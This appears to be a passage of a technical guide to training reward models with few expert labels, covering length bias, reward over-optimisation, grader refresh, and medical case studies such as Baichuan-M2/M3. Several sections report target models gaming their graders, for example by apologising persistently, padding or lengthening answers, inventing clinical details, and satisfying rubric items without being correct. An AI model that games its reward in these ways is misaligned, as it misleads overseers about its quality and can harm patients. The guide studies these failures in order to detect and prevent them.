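The team varied the documents instead of asking lawyers for more questions. For each of the 100 questions, it built six sets of ten passages. Three sets contained the right passage and nine distractors. The other three contained only distractors, so the right response was to decline to answer. Four language models responded to every question with each of its six sets, giving 2,400 responses.

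An AI judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then labelled each response on four criteria:

1. Does it attempt an answer or abstain?
2. Is it faithful, meaning that the supplied passages support it?
3. Is it correct, meaning that it reaches the same conclusion as the expert's reference answer?
4. Is it complete, meaning that it includes the rule or exception that justifies the conclusion?

When the right passage is present, the criteria apply in order, so the first one on which two responses differ decides which is better. Attempting an answer is better than abstaining. A wrong answer that the passages support therefore ranks above a correct answer that contains an unsupported claim. When the right passage is missing, only the first criterion counts, and abstaining is better than answering. The four responses to each set of passages give six comparisons, or 3,600 in all. The team discarded ties, leaving 1,220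 pairs.

The questions, passages and reference answers contain the lawyers' knowledge, and the AI judge only has to compare responses with them. Three other AI judges labelled the same responses. Agreement across the four judges was 94.2% on correctness and 84.3% on faithfulness. Rebuilding the pairs from independent labels preserved 91.7% of them and reversed 1.2%. But no lawyer checked the labels, and AI judges can make the same mistake.

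The responses differ on whether to answer at all in 957 of the pairs, or 78%, and on whether the legal conclusion is correct in only 56.

#### The length bias and its repair

Refusals in these pairs averaged about 11 tokens and the answers opposite them about 100, so a refusal could be identified by its length. The grader, a language model tuned with DPO, was sensitive to length because it scored responses using the log-probabilities of their tokens. Each token adds a negative number to the total, so a simple sum favours short responses. The team used the average per token on its legal test, but training on pairs with such different lengths still worked poorly.

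The team repaired the pairs by having Ministral-8B rewrite the short response in each one. It expanded correct refusals into two or three sentences explaining what information was missing, and replaced incorrect refusals with confident answers written without looking at the passages. The table gives accuracy on 280 held-out legal pairs rewritten the same way.

| Pairs used to tune Ministral-8B | Accuracy (%) |
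|---|---|
| None | 59.3 |
| 1,600 general pairs | 67.6 |
| 940 legal pairs, original | 61.9 |
| General and original legal pairs | 66.0 |
| 940 legal pairs, length-balanced | 81.8 |
| General and length-balanced legal pairs | 84.9 |

The best result is 25.6 points above the untuned model. General pairs alone helped more than the original legal pairs did, so a badly built set of domain labels can be less useful than general pairs with no domain labels. The rejected responses were also essential. On a subset of 156 test pairs, training the model only to imitate preferred responses raised accuracy from 56.4% to 58.3%, while DPO on the same data raised it to 91.7%.

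I would not expect a gain of 25 points elsewhere, though.

The training and held-out pairs came from the same rewriter, so part of what the grader learned may be that rewriter's style. On ContextualJudgeBench, which the team did not change, Ministral-8B scored 73.7% after training with the original legal pairs and 72.7% with the repaired ones. The 280 test pairs also come from only about 20 questions, so they provide much less information than 280 independent pairs would.

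#### From Victoria to the United States

The team also tested the tuned graders on American law. On 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, Ministral-8B improved from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before tuning, it chose "Yes" almost every time, getting all the "Yes" questions right but only 0.3% of the "No" questions. After tuning, it got 60.7% of the "Yes" questions and 74.2% of the "No" questions right, so it had begun to use the statute.

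On 117 bar exam questions it rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, a gain well within the margin of error. Two Qwen models gained at most 2.6 points on either test. The skill that transferred was probably checking an answer against the supplied text, since Victorian criminal law is little help with American housing disputes. The team didn't use any of these graders to train a target model.

### Other ways to stretch a few labels

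A general AI judge can label more pairs, but its labels may be poor. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an AI judge's labels matched the original human labels only 68% of the time. The paper therefore studies how to weight cheap labels towards a small target set, such as 3,000 pairs with sophisticated, specialised prompts.

Another approach, used in *MemReward* (2026), spreads known rewards to similar questions through a graph that links them. With 20% of the questions labelled, it came within 2.1 points of full labelling. The predicted rewards may have contributed little to this result. When the researchers flipped half of them at random, making them no more accurate than chance, the average score fell by only 1.01 points.

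#### Merging in a domain model

Domain knowledge can also come from another model's weights. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, averaged a general grader with a language model tuned on domain material:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{domain}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{grader}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the main layers, and the merged model keeps the grader's scoring layer. With $\lambda=0.35$, a weight that is 0.2 in the domain model and 0.4 in the grader becomes 0.33 in the merged model. Averaging makes sense only because both models started from the same pretrained model, so their weights still correspond.

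Merging needs only a small set of domain preference pairs, which is used to choose $\lambda$. Merging in a mathematics model raised the grader's accuracy on mathematical pairs from 68.2% to 85.2%, while fine-tuning the grader on the small set raised it only to 68.7%. Using the merged grader to choose the best of 16 answers to school mathematics problems raised the share of correct answers from 35.3% to 40.5%.

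Domain knowledge may not explain every gain. On coding pairs, one mathematics model helped slightly more than a coding model did (85.7% against 84.3%), which suggests that some of the benefit came from better general reasoning. The team tested only mathematics and code, on 7-billion-parameter models that are now old. The results don't show whether the method works for medicine or law, but trying it takes minutes if a suitable domain model exists.

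#### Learning a reward from demonstrations

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) derives a grader from demonstrations alone. Its method, PARED, turns each response into eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from a general AI judge, the length, and the shares of several topics. A simple classifier learns to tell the demonstrations from the target's responses. The reward for a response is $\log D$, where $D$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the response is a demonstration. PARED retrains the classifier on the target's latest responses as the target changes.

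AI models served as the "experts": GPT-5.1 wrote demonstrations for adults and for children, and another AI model judged the results. With 500 demonstrations, the target model beat the original in 57.9% of decided comparisons after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and in 65.5% after adding PARED. With 4,000 demonstrations, fine-tuning alone reached 79.0%, fine-tuning followed by DPO reached 82.0%, and fine-tuning followed by PARED reached 85.8%.

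The small number of features made one failure easy to diagnose. When the team froze the classifier, the target model began writing longer responses because the classifier scored them as more like demonstrations. Average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the win rate fell to 58.1%. Retraining the classifier prevented this, as did leaving length out of the features, which gave a win rate of 83.7% even with the classifier frozen.

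PARED's results also depend on the target. With Gemma 3-4B, it reached 61.8% after fine-tuning, while training directly on the AI judge's helpfulness and harmlessness scores reached 75.9%. The hospital's difficulty would be choosing the features. If none of them reflects whether the medical advice is correct, the classifier can't learn to reward correct advice.

### Expert disagreement as a ceiling

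A grader can't agree perfectly with experts who disagree with each other. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a medical answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Most of the variation in the labels (81.8%) was tied to the particular case, while the criterion explained 15.8% and the physician's identity 2.4%. Harsh or lenient physicians were therefore not the main cause of disagreement, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement but explained only about 3% of the variation, so fuller test cases should help a little.

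The ceiling this puts on accuracy is not simply the rate at which two experts agree. Suppose two physicians agree on 77.5% of items, and the best possible grader always gives the answer most physicians would give. If each physician follows that majority view with the same probability $a$ on every item, then

$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.775,\qquad a\approx 0.87$$

and the grader can match a single physician 87% of the time. If physicians instead agree completely on 55% of items and toss a coin on the rest, it can match one only 77.5% of the time. A grader that scores 77% could therefore be almost perfect or have ten points left to gain.

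Taking the majority vote of three physicians raises the reliability of the test labels from 87% to about 95% in the first situation, but it doesn't help with the coin tosses. A grader can also outperform individual physicians when a majority sets the standard. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader matched the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 judgements. Individual physicians averaged 92.3% against a reference built from their colleagues' judgements.

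The ceiling probably also differs between criteria. In the study of business proposals, the edited model matched the expert's score exactly 36% of the time for technical validity but only 4% of the time for innovativeness. Lin, Hirota and colleagues think this is because a reader can judge technical validity largely from the proposal itself, while judging innovativeness depends on outside knowledge and personal values.

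### Building the test set

Med-RewardBench, by Ding and colleagues, shows how to build a test of medical graders and some of the problems that can arise. The team took questions about medical images from five public datasets and kept those that fewer than three of five small models could answer. Clinicians then removed or rewrote unsuitable questions, leaving 1,026 that covered 13 organs and body regions. Twelve models wrote answers, and the team drew two at random for each question. Three general practitioners with four to five years' experience chose the better answer on six dimensions, including accuracy, relevance and comprehensiveness.

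OpenAI's o1 agreed with the practitioners most often of the 32 models, at 68.9%. GPT-4o agreed 52.1% of the time, and the medical models between 51% and 58%. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so these scores can't be used to judge current ones.

The team also tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, which started at 52.2%. Supervised fine-tuning brought it to 57.5% and DPO to 54.9%. This training used no expert labels. DPO treated answers from a 72-billion-parameter model as good and answers from a 2-billion-parameter model as bad, and a grader trained on such labels mostly learns to recognise the larger model.

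The benchmark's team reports that at least two of the three practitioners agreed on every answer it checked. This check is weaker than it sounds, because when three people choose between two options, at least two always agree. The useful measure is the share of answers on which all three agree.

### How much a test score can tell

If a grader agrees with the experts on a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

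$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 80% accuracy on 200 pairs, the margin of error is 5.5 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be from 74% to 85%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

| Test pairs | Margin at 80% accuracy | Expert hours at ten pairs an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 10 |
| 200 | ±5.5 points | 20 |
| 500 | ±3.5 points | 50 |
| 1,500 | ±2.0 points | 150 |

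Comparing two graders on the same pairs is more efficient, because only the pairs that exactly one of them gets right matter. Suppose one grader gets 160 of 200 pairs right, another gets 168, and they differ on 24. The second was then right on 16 of those 24 and the first on 8. By McNemar's test, two equally good graders would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so a lead of four percentage points is still weak evidence that the second grader is better.

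Picking the highest-scoring of many candidate graders tends to overstate its accuracy. If ten graders all had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the highest score on 200 pairs would be about 84%. The hospital should choose a grader using one set of labels and measure the chosen grader's accuracy on another.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Pairs about the same patient are not, so it's better to collect one pair from each of 200 patients than ten from each of 20.

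### What to test besides average accuracy

Two graders with the same average can fail in very different ways, and a few cheap checks will find the most common problems.

- **Length.** If physicians preferred the longer draft in 140 of 200 pairs, a rule that always picks the longer one scores 70% without reading a word. Accuracy on the other 60 pairs is the real test, although its margin is about ten points.
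- **Style.** Rewriting a draft in a warmer or more formal tone shouldn't change its score much. Changing one drug dose and nothing else should.
- **Order.** A grader that compares two drafts should give the same verdict when they swap places. In the tests for *JudgePanel*, Llama-3.3-70B had an accuracy of 63.1% on JudgeBench but was right in both orders on only 46.9% of pairs.
- **Subgroups.** Accuracy should hold up across specialties, patient groups and kinds of request. Med-RewardBench has at most 80 cases per organ, so differences of a few points between organs mean nothing.
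- **Kinds of error.** The tuned grader that Zheng and colleagues trained still missed nearly half of the missing prerequisites and about a third of the omitted safety checks, despite its score of 86.6%. They recommend reporting errors found and false alarms alongside the average.
- **Pairs outside the domain.** Patients will also ask about parking and bills, and narrow tuning can damage judgement elsewhere. Merging a mathematics model into the DogeRM grader lowered its accuracy on difficult chat pairs from 47.6% to 44.5%.

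*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, adds calibration and downstream behaviour to the list. A grader is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often physicians prefer the drafts it favours. For example, among pairs where the Bradley-Terry formula gives the favoured draft an 80% chance, physicians should prefer that draft about 80% of the time. Downstream behaviour is what happens when the grader is used. To check it, the hospital can have the grader choose among several of the target's drafts for each of 100 messages, then ask physicians to compare its choices with randomly chosen drafts, without telling them which is which.

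## Using the auxiliary model as a grader

Training the target on a grader's scores gradually moves the target's outputs away from the ones the experts judged. Developers therefore need to know when to stop training and when to go back to the experts.

### The training loop

At each step of training, the target writes several outputs for each prompt in a batch, and the grader scores them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the target's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The adjusted target then writes the outputs for the next step.

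A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each output only with the others for the same prompt. Suppose the hospital's target writes four replies to a message about a rash, and the grader scores them 7, 5, 4 and 4. Each reply's advantage is its score minus the average of 5, which gives +2, 0, −1 and −1. The update makes the tokens of the first reply more probable and those of the last two less probable, with a cap on how much one update can change.

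Training uses only the score differences within the group, so a grader that is equally harsh on every reply does no harm, but one that gives all four replies the same score provides no training signal.

Having the grader pick the best of $n$ outputs from a frozen target also shifts the distribution of outputs. The KL divergence from the original distribution is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 0.6 for $n=4$, 1.8 for $n=16$, and 8 for $n=8{,}192$. Reinforcement learning can shift the distribution much further.

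### Why the score and the quality come apart

Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour the grader rewards by mistake. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a grader that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The target model began to apologise persistently, its scores rose, and the training run collapsed.

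Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish several ways in which this can happen. The mildest is random error. If the grader's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the real share of any lead in the score is

$$\frac{\text{variance of true quality}}{\text{variance of true quality}+\text{variance of noise}}$$

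With equal variances, a reply that scores 2 points above the mean is expected to be only 1 point better than the mean. This is harmless because replies with higher scores are still better on average.

True quality falls while the score rises only if something else goes wrong, and Gao and colleagues mainly blame outputs unlike any that the grader learned from. For example, if the longer reply is usually better in a few hundred physician-labelled pairs because the shorter one leaves something out, the grader can learn to prefer length. That does little damage while replies run from 80 to 200 words, but training will push them towards 900.

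Having few labels makes both problems worse. The scores are noisier, and the grader has fewer examples that separate a good feature from the features that usually accompany it. Gao and colleagues found that graders of any size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. That threshold comes from GPT-3-era models and conflicted with other results at OpenAI, so it isn't a minimum for a modern grader.

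*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the same updates that raise the expected score also produce the outputs on which the grader is most wrong. Leaving the grader unchanged is therefore risky, and the target's latest outputs are especially useful for experts to label.

### How far can training go?

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter grader in place of people. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller graders on 90,000 of them, and trained a target against the smaller graders. The large grader's score served as the true reward. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the target and its starting point, they found that the true reward followed

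$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how fast the grader's errors reduce that improvement. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the slope of the curve, $a-b-b\ln d$, is zero when $\ln d=1$, so true reward peaks at $d=e\approx2.72$, or a KL divergence of about 7.4. True reward returns to zero when $\ln d=a/b=2$, at a KL divergence of about 54.6, and after that the target is worse than before training.

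| KL divergence | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.12 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 10.00 | −1.51 |

If the best stopping point is in doubt, it is better to stop early. Stopping at a KL divergence of 4, well before the peak, gives up only 4% of the best possible gain, while continuing to 20 gives up 17%, and the shortfall keeps growing after that.

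A better grader has a smaller $b$, and small changes in $b$ have a large effect. Lowering $b$ to 0.4 moves the peak out to a KL divergence of 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. In the experiments, larger graders had smaller values of $b$, while making the target larger hardly changed where the peak fell. But $a$ and $b$ aren't known in advance for a new grader. Fitting them requires measuring true quality at several points in training, and those measurements would themselves show when to stop.

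The KL penalty made true reward level off sooner but didn't improve the true reward achieved at a given KL divergence, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Even so, a hospital shouldn't count on the penalty to replace checks by physicians.

#### What more labels buy

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but couldn't find a clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

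$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the grader and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow. If $K$ is well below $\ln M$, the target is too close to its starting point to use everything the labels contain. If $K$ is well above $\ln M$, the labels can't support the extra freedom and over-optimisation becomes a risk. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

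Going from 600 comparisons to 6,000 raises $\ln M$ only from 6.4 to 8.7. By this formula, ten times the expert work would justify a KL budget about a third larger and bring a gain about 17% larger. The formula describes only how the budget and gain grow with $M$. The actual budget also depends on how much a label on one prompt reveals about others, which the theory represents with a separate constant.

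Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gain depends on $M$, using small graders trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and treating a 70-billion-parameter grader's scores as the truth. The square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain, far more than a straight line did, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well with the smallest grader. They selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model, and they haven't yet tested the law with human preferences or while training a target model.

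The theory also assumes that someone chose the comparisons in advance, without knowing anything about the quality of the outputs. It doesn't cover an expert who labels new outputs as the target changes. Gao and colleagues give a rough estimate of what that could be worth. If developers split the same distance $d$ into $k$ equal stretches and train a new grader for each one, the formula becomes

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d+b\ln k)$$

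In the example above, four stretches would raise the true reward at a KL divergence of 54.6 from 0 to 5.1. This optimistically assumes that each new grader is as good on the target's new outputs as the first grader was on the original ones.

### Refreshing the grader with written feedback

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested graders that learn from written critiques. In both tasks, a stronger AI model stood in for the human expert, and the grader started as a copy of the target model.

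- **Short stories.** Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word stories on 500 training prompts. Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert.
- **Research plans.** Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment on an AI alignment research proposal. There were about 300 training proposals, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert.

For each output it judged, the expert model wrote a detailed critique and gave a score out of 100. Each training cycle trained the target against the grader, then paused to collect new critiques of the target's latest outputs and update the grader with them.

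To find the ceiling, Ye and Benton trained each target directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 scored outputs. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They stopped these runs by hand when the outputs began to lose variety, so the ceiling depends partly on when they stopped. The table shows the share of each gain that the other methods recovered, and how many fewer expert judgements those methods needed than direct training.

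| Grader | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unimproved, with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Prompted with rubrics | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques, smaller batches | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques, largest batches | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Ye and Benton used the expert model to find the checkpoint just before quality fell. A team without an expert couldn't do this, so the unimproved grader's results are slightly better than such a team should expect.

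#### Changing the prompt

In the prompting experiments, the expert model read ten outputs with both sets of judgements and wrote a rubric to bring the grader's judgements closer to the expert's. Ye and Benton generated 10 or 20 such rubrics at a time and combined the best three. They trained for 50 steps, had the expert score 100 new outputs, and continued unless the average score had fallen significantly.

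The first rubric helped with the stories, but later ones helped little. After training had exploited the grader once, changing its instructions rarely restored its original judgement. For the research plans, the grader with rubrics did no better than the unimproved grader. Haiku 4.5 was already a much better judge than Qwen3-8B, so instructions could probably improve it less.

Giving the grader five complete examples of the expert's grading worked worse than giving it a rubric. Giving it separate examples for every story prompt recovered about 35%, but the same approach didn't help with the research plans. Ye and Benton also tried to select the most informative outputs for the expert to judge, using either those on which the grader was inconsistent or those on which it disagreed most with the expert, but neither method beat a random sample.

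Most of the roughly 3,000 expert judgements in the story experiment were used to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimisation. Writing a rubric took only ten judgements. A hospital that budgets only for writing the rubric will badly underestimate how many expert judgements it needs.

#### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores worked much better. The lightest version for stories started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 every 500 steps. The grader judged 64 stories at each step, or 32,000 for every 1,500 that the expert judged.

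That is a large saving, but the first 3,000 critiques still take a lot of expert work. Smaller batches may not work. In the story task, fine-tuning on a small number of critiques made the grader agree with the expert less than before, and agreement improved only with more data and repeated passes over it.

However, the experts may not have to give scores. In one variant, the grader saw the expert's critique, wrote its own assessments, and then learned only from the ones that didn't mention the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gain on the story task, whether or not the grader also saw the expert's score.

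A grader that gave only a scalar score, with no critique, did badly. Ye and Benton trained it on as many judgements as the largest fine-tuning run had used. Each update restored its agreement with the expert on current outputs, but the agreement quickly collapsed again, and over-optimisation began within 200 steps.

This weakens the usual case for scalar graders in reinforcement learning. Generative graders have given poor training signals when developers took the reward from the probability of a verdict such as "A is better". Ye and Benton's graders instead wrote out a score from 0 to 100, which can capture small differences. Their scalar grader started from an ordinary language model, and a scalar grader already trained on many general preference pairs might perform better.

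The critiques also have to be updated as the target changes. In another test, Ye and Benton used the grader from each round to train a new copy of the original target. The second- and third-round graders recovered the whole gain, but the first-round grader, which had seen only the original target's outputs, did not. Testing the graders on those outputs would not have revealed this difference, because they all agreed with the expert about equally well there.

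#### How far the result carries

The experts in this study were AI models. Their scores varied, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points when Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, but a panel of physicians would also disagree about what a good reply is. The study covers only two tasks and two targets, with one or two runs per method, and results varied noticeably between repeated runs.

The expert model also provided the final scores. If Opus 4.1 overrates a certain kind of ending, a target that learns to write that ending will appear to improve. Gao and colleagues excluded this problem from their experiments by treating the large grader's score as the truth. Human experts have similar biases, and a hospital could reduce the risk by having different physicians do the final evaluation.

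### Advantage correlation

Knowing in advance which grader will work would save developers a great deal of training. To predict this, Ye and Benton use advantage correlation, which measures how much the grader and the expert agree on which outputs are better than the target's average output for the same prompt.

The measure comes from a short calculation. The goal is to raise the expert's average score $r_E$ over the target's outputs:

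$$J=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_E(x,y)\big]$$

A training step changes the probability of each output by some amount $\Delta\pi$, so the goal changes by

$$\Delta J=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \Delta\pi(y\mid x)\,r_E(x,y)\Big]$$

Now suppose that training raises or lowers each output's probability in proportion to its current probability and to the grader's advantage $A_G$. With step size $\eta$, this means $\Delta\pi\approx\eta\,\pi A_G$, and therefore

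$$\Delta J\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_E A_G\big]=\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_E A_G\big]$$

The last step replaces the expert's score with the expert's advantage $A_E$. It changes nothing, because the grader's advantages average zero for each prompt. Dividing by the standard deviations for each prompt and averaging over prompts gives the correlation:

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_E A_G\mid x]}{\sigma[A_E\mid x]\;\sigma[A_G\mid x]}\right]$$

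Suppose the grader scores four replies 60, 70, 80 and 90, and a physician scores them 40, 60, 50 and 70. The grader's advantages are −15, −5, 5 and 15, and the physician's are −15, 5, −5 and 15. The products average 100 and each standard deviation is the square root of 125, so the correlation is $100/125=0.8$.

Correlating the raw scores across all prompts could mislead. If replies about refills tend to be better than replies about rashes, a grader that gave every refill reply the same high score and every rash reply the same low score would show a positive correlation, but it would be useless for choosing between two replies about a rash.

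Measuring advantage correlation cleanly takes about 1,000 expert scores. Ye and Benton used 16 outputs for each of 50 story prompts and 60 research proposals. A physician scoring ten outputs an hour would need roughly 100 hours to produce 1,000 scores. The same scores can be used to compare any number of candidate graders, which is useful because the candidate rubrics varied by about 0.1 either way.

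Among graders built in the same way, a higher starting correlation usually led to a better target. The starting correlation was a less reliable guide across different kinds of grader, as some prompts with worked examples had high correlations but still failed sooner than rubrics. A positive correlation also doesn't guarantee progress, since the expert's score sometimes fell in later rounds of the story task while the correlation was still positive.

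The calculation assumes small, independent changes to each output's probability, which doesn't fully hold in real training. A closely related estimate, which used the training gradients directly, nearly always predicted improvement even when quality was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that quality can drop suddenly, when the target starts to ramble or make things up, but never improves as suddenly. Advantage correlation is therefore reasonable for choosing a grader but poor for deciding when to stop training.

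### Baichuan-M2

*Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter medical model that the Chinese company Baichuan trained with a much larger grading system, which it calls a verifier. In this system, one trained model writes scoring criteria for each conversation, and a general language model checks the medical model's answer against them.

Medical experts first set out what to assess, such as diagnostic accuracy, sensible questioning and empathy. Language models proposed criteria, and the experts chose the ones that suited each case and weighted them from −10 to 10, with negative weights for things an answer shouldn't do. Other language models expanded this material into a larger dataset, and the team trained the criteria-writing model on it.

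On 100 cases, the criteria it wrote matched the experts' choices 92.7% of the time. This measure is generous because GPT-4.1 counted two criteria as a match if it judged that they concerned the same aspect of care, so a criterion about the wrong drug could match one about the right drug.

The target went through three stages of reinforcement learning, first on problems with definite answers, then on open medical questions scored against the generated criteria, and finally on conversations with simulated patients. The simulated patients combined real, de-identified medical records with a personality and a social background. The system wrote new criteria to fit each conversation as it developed.

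The team left out the KL penalty so that it wouldn't limit the reward's growth. The target soon began to include everything it could, and its answers grew longer, which is a familiar problem. To counter this, the team added a bonus of 4 divided by the square root of the answer's length, which comes to 0.2 for 400 tokens and 0.1 for 1,600. Only answers that scored well relative to their group could earn the bonus, and only after the group as a whole had passed a quality threshold. Otherwise the target could have earned it with short, bad answers.

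The trained model, Baichuan-M2, scored 34.7 on the hard portion of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations scored against criteria written by physicians. Among the models the team compared, only GPT-5 scored higher, at 46.2. Medical experts also compared Baichuan-M2 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on 57 complex cases from Chinese hospitals. They preferred Baichuan-M2's communication in 67% of evaluations but its safety in only 34%, with the rest split between ties and gpt-oss-120B. These results are for the whole system, including extra medical pretraining and 2 million fine-tuning examples, so they don't show how much the verifier contributed.

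#### The next version

Baichuan later assessed the method less favourably. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes it as "highly susceptible" to over-optimisation. The target learned to write wordy answers, use defensive stock phrases and invent clinical details. The team blamed its criteria, which it had written from the question alone and did not update as the target's answers changed.

The new version adds criteria based on the target's behaviour. A model looks for answers that score well despite a hidden defect and drafts a criterion against that defect. Human experts then review the draft. The criterion takes effect only if the defect is common, and it is retired once the target stops showing the defect. This uses expert time well, since the experts only have to check a proposed criterion against examples of the defect.

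A second system splits each answer into factual claims and searches medical sources for evidence. Unsupported claims barely lower the target model's score until its other scores are high, because an early penalty could teach it simply to say less. To save time, the system reuses verdicts on claims with similar meanings, which cuts outside searches by about 85% but can confuse claims that differ only in a drug's dose. The team says it corrects for this elsewhere in the scoring, but a hospital should check dose errors separately.

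Baichuan-M3 scored 44.4 on the hard portion of HealthBench. However, HealthBench also scores answers against lists of criteria, so a high score may partly reflect habits that training against such lists encourages.

### A better grader doesn't repair a bad rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured those habits in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts, each with its own rubric, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three frontier models checked the grading. On the medical answers Qwen gave before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of rubric items and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

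That nine-point difference became much larger in training. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the target had newly satisfied according to its grader and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The weak grader often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, or when it implied something but never stated it.

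On HealthBench, the target trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The target trained with the strong grader kept improving until the end of training. On this evidence alone, the strong grader seems to have solved the problem.

The judges on the panel preferred the trained target's answers to the original's on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained target's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or avoiding a fault. The target could therefore raise its score by adding material, whether or not it was right.

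The judges here were AI models, and each configuration had only one training run. Still, the result suggests that the hospital's physicians who check on training should sometimes compare drafts without the rubric, so that they don't repeat its omissions.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the target's prompt, sampled ten answers per question, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks while the target is learning to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score, whereas the grader's own score kept rising almost to the end. But because the signal depends on the rubric, it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

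### When to stop and when to refresh

For the hospital, the procedure below would take about 300 physician hours with six checks and one refresh, not counting the time spent on labels to build the grader. This estimate assumes ten judgements an hour, which is probably too fast for written critiques.

1. **Choose between candidate graders.** Physicians score 16 drafts for each of 60 messages, and the hospital picks the grader with the highest advantage correlation. This takes about 96 hours.
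2. **Train in short stretches.** The hospital saves a copy of the target every 50 steps. In coding tasks, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that the point at which exploiting the grader becomes dominant varies substantially between repeated runs. A step count that was safe last time may not be safe again.
3. **Watch the cheap signals.** These include average length, KL divergence from the original target, and the score from a second grader built on a different model. If the grader's score rises and the second grader's doesn't, the physicians should look at the drafts straight away.
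4. **Ask the physicians.** Every 100 steps or so, they compare the latest drafts with those of the best saved copy on 100 messages, without knowing which is which. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so one result of 45% for the new drafts means little.
5. **Stop after repeated falls.** *EvalStop* (2026) tested a rule that ends a run after several consecutive drops in an evaluation score and keeps the best copy. On a workload made up mostly of this kind of training, 98% of the runs it stopped were in fact over-optimising, and it caught 99% of those that were. Physicians' comparisons are noisier, so two consecutive losses, or one result below 40%, would be a sensible trigger. Going back to the saved copy matters because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse.
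6. **Refresh the grader.** Physicians write critiques of about 1,500 randomly chosen drafts from the saved copy. The hospital then has to decide whether to train the grader on these alone or together with the old ones, a choice that *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) sets out along with several others. Keeping both is the cautious option, since the grader still has to judge ordinary drafts. Where human critiques already exist for part of the training data, developers can update the auxiliary model at every training step, as in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026).
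7. **Resume, or start again.** Training can continue from the saved copy. If that copy already has bad habits, the hospital can retrain the original target with the refreshed grader, which costs computing time but no extra labels. When a refresh no longer produces drafts that physicians prefer, the hospital should keep the best copy and have different physicians evaluate it on messages that played no part in training or stopping.

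## Using the auxiliary model to label data for a stronger target

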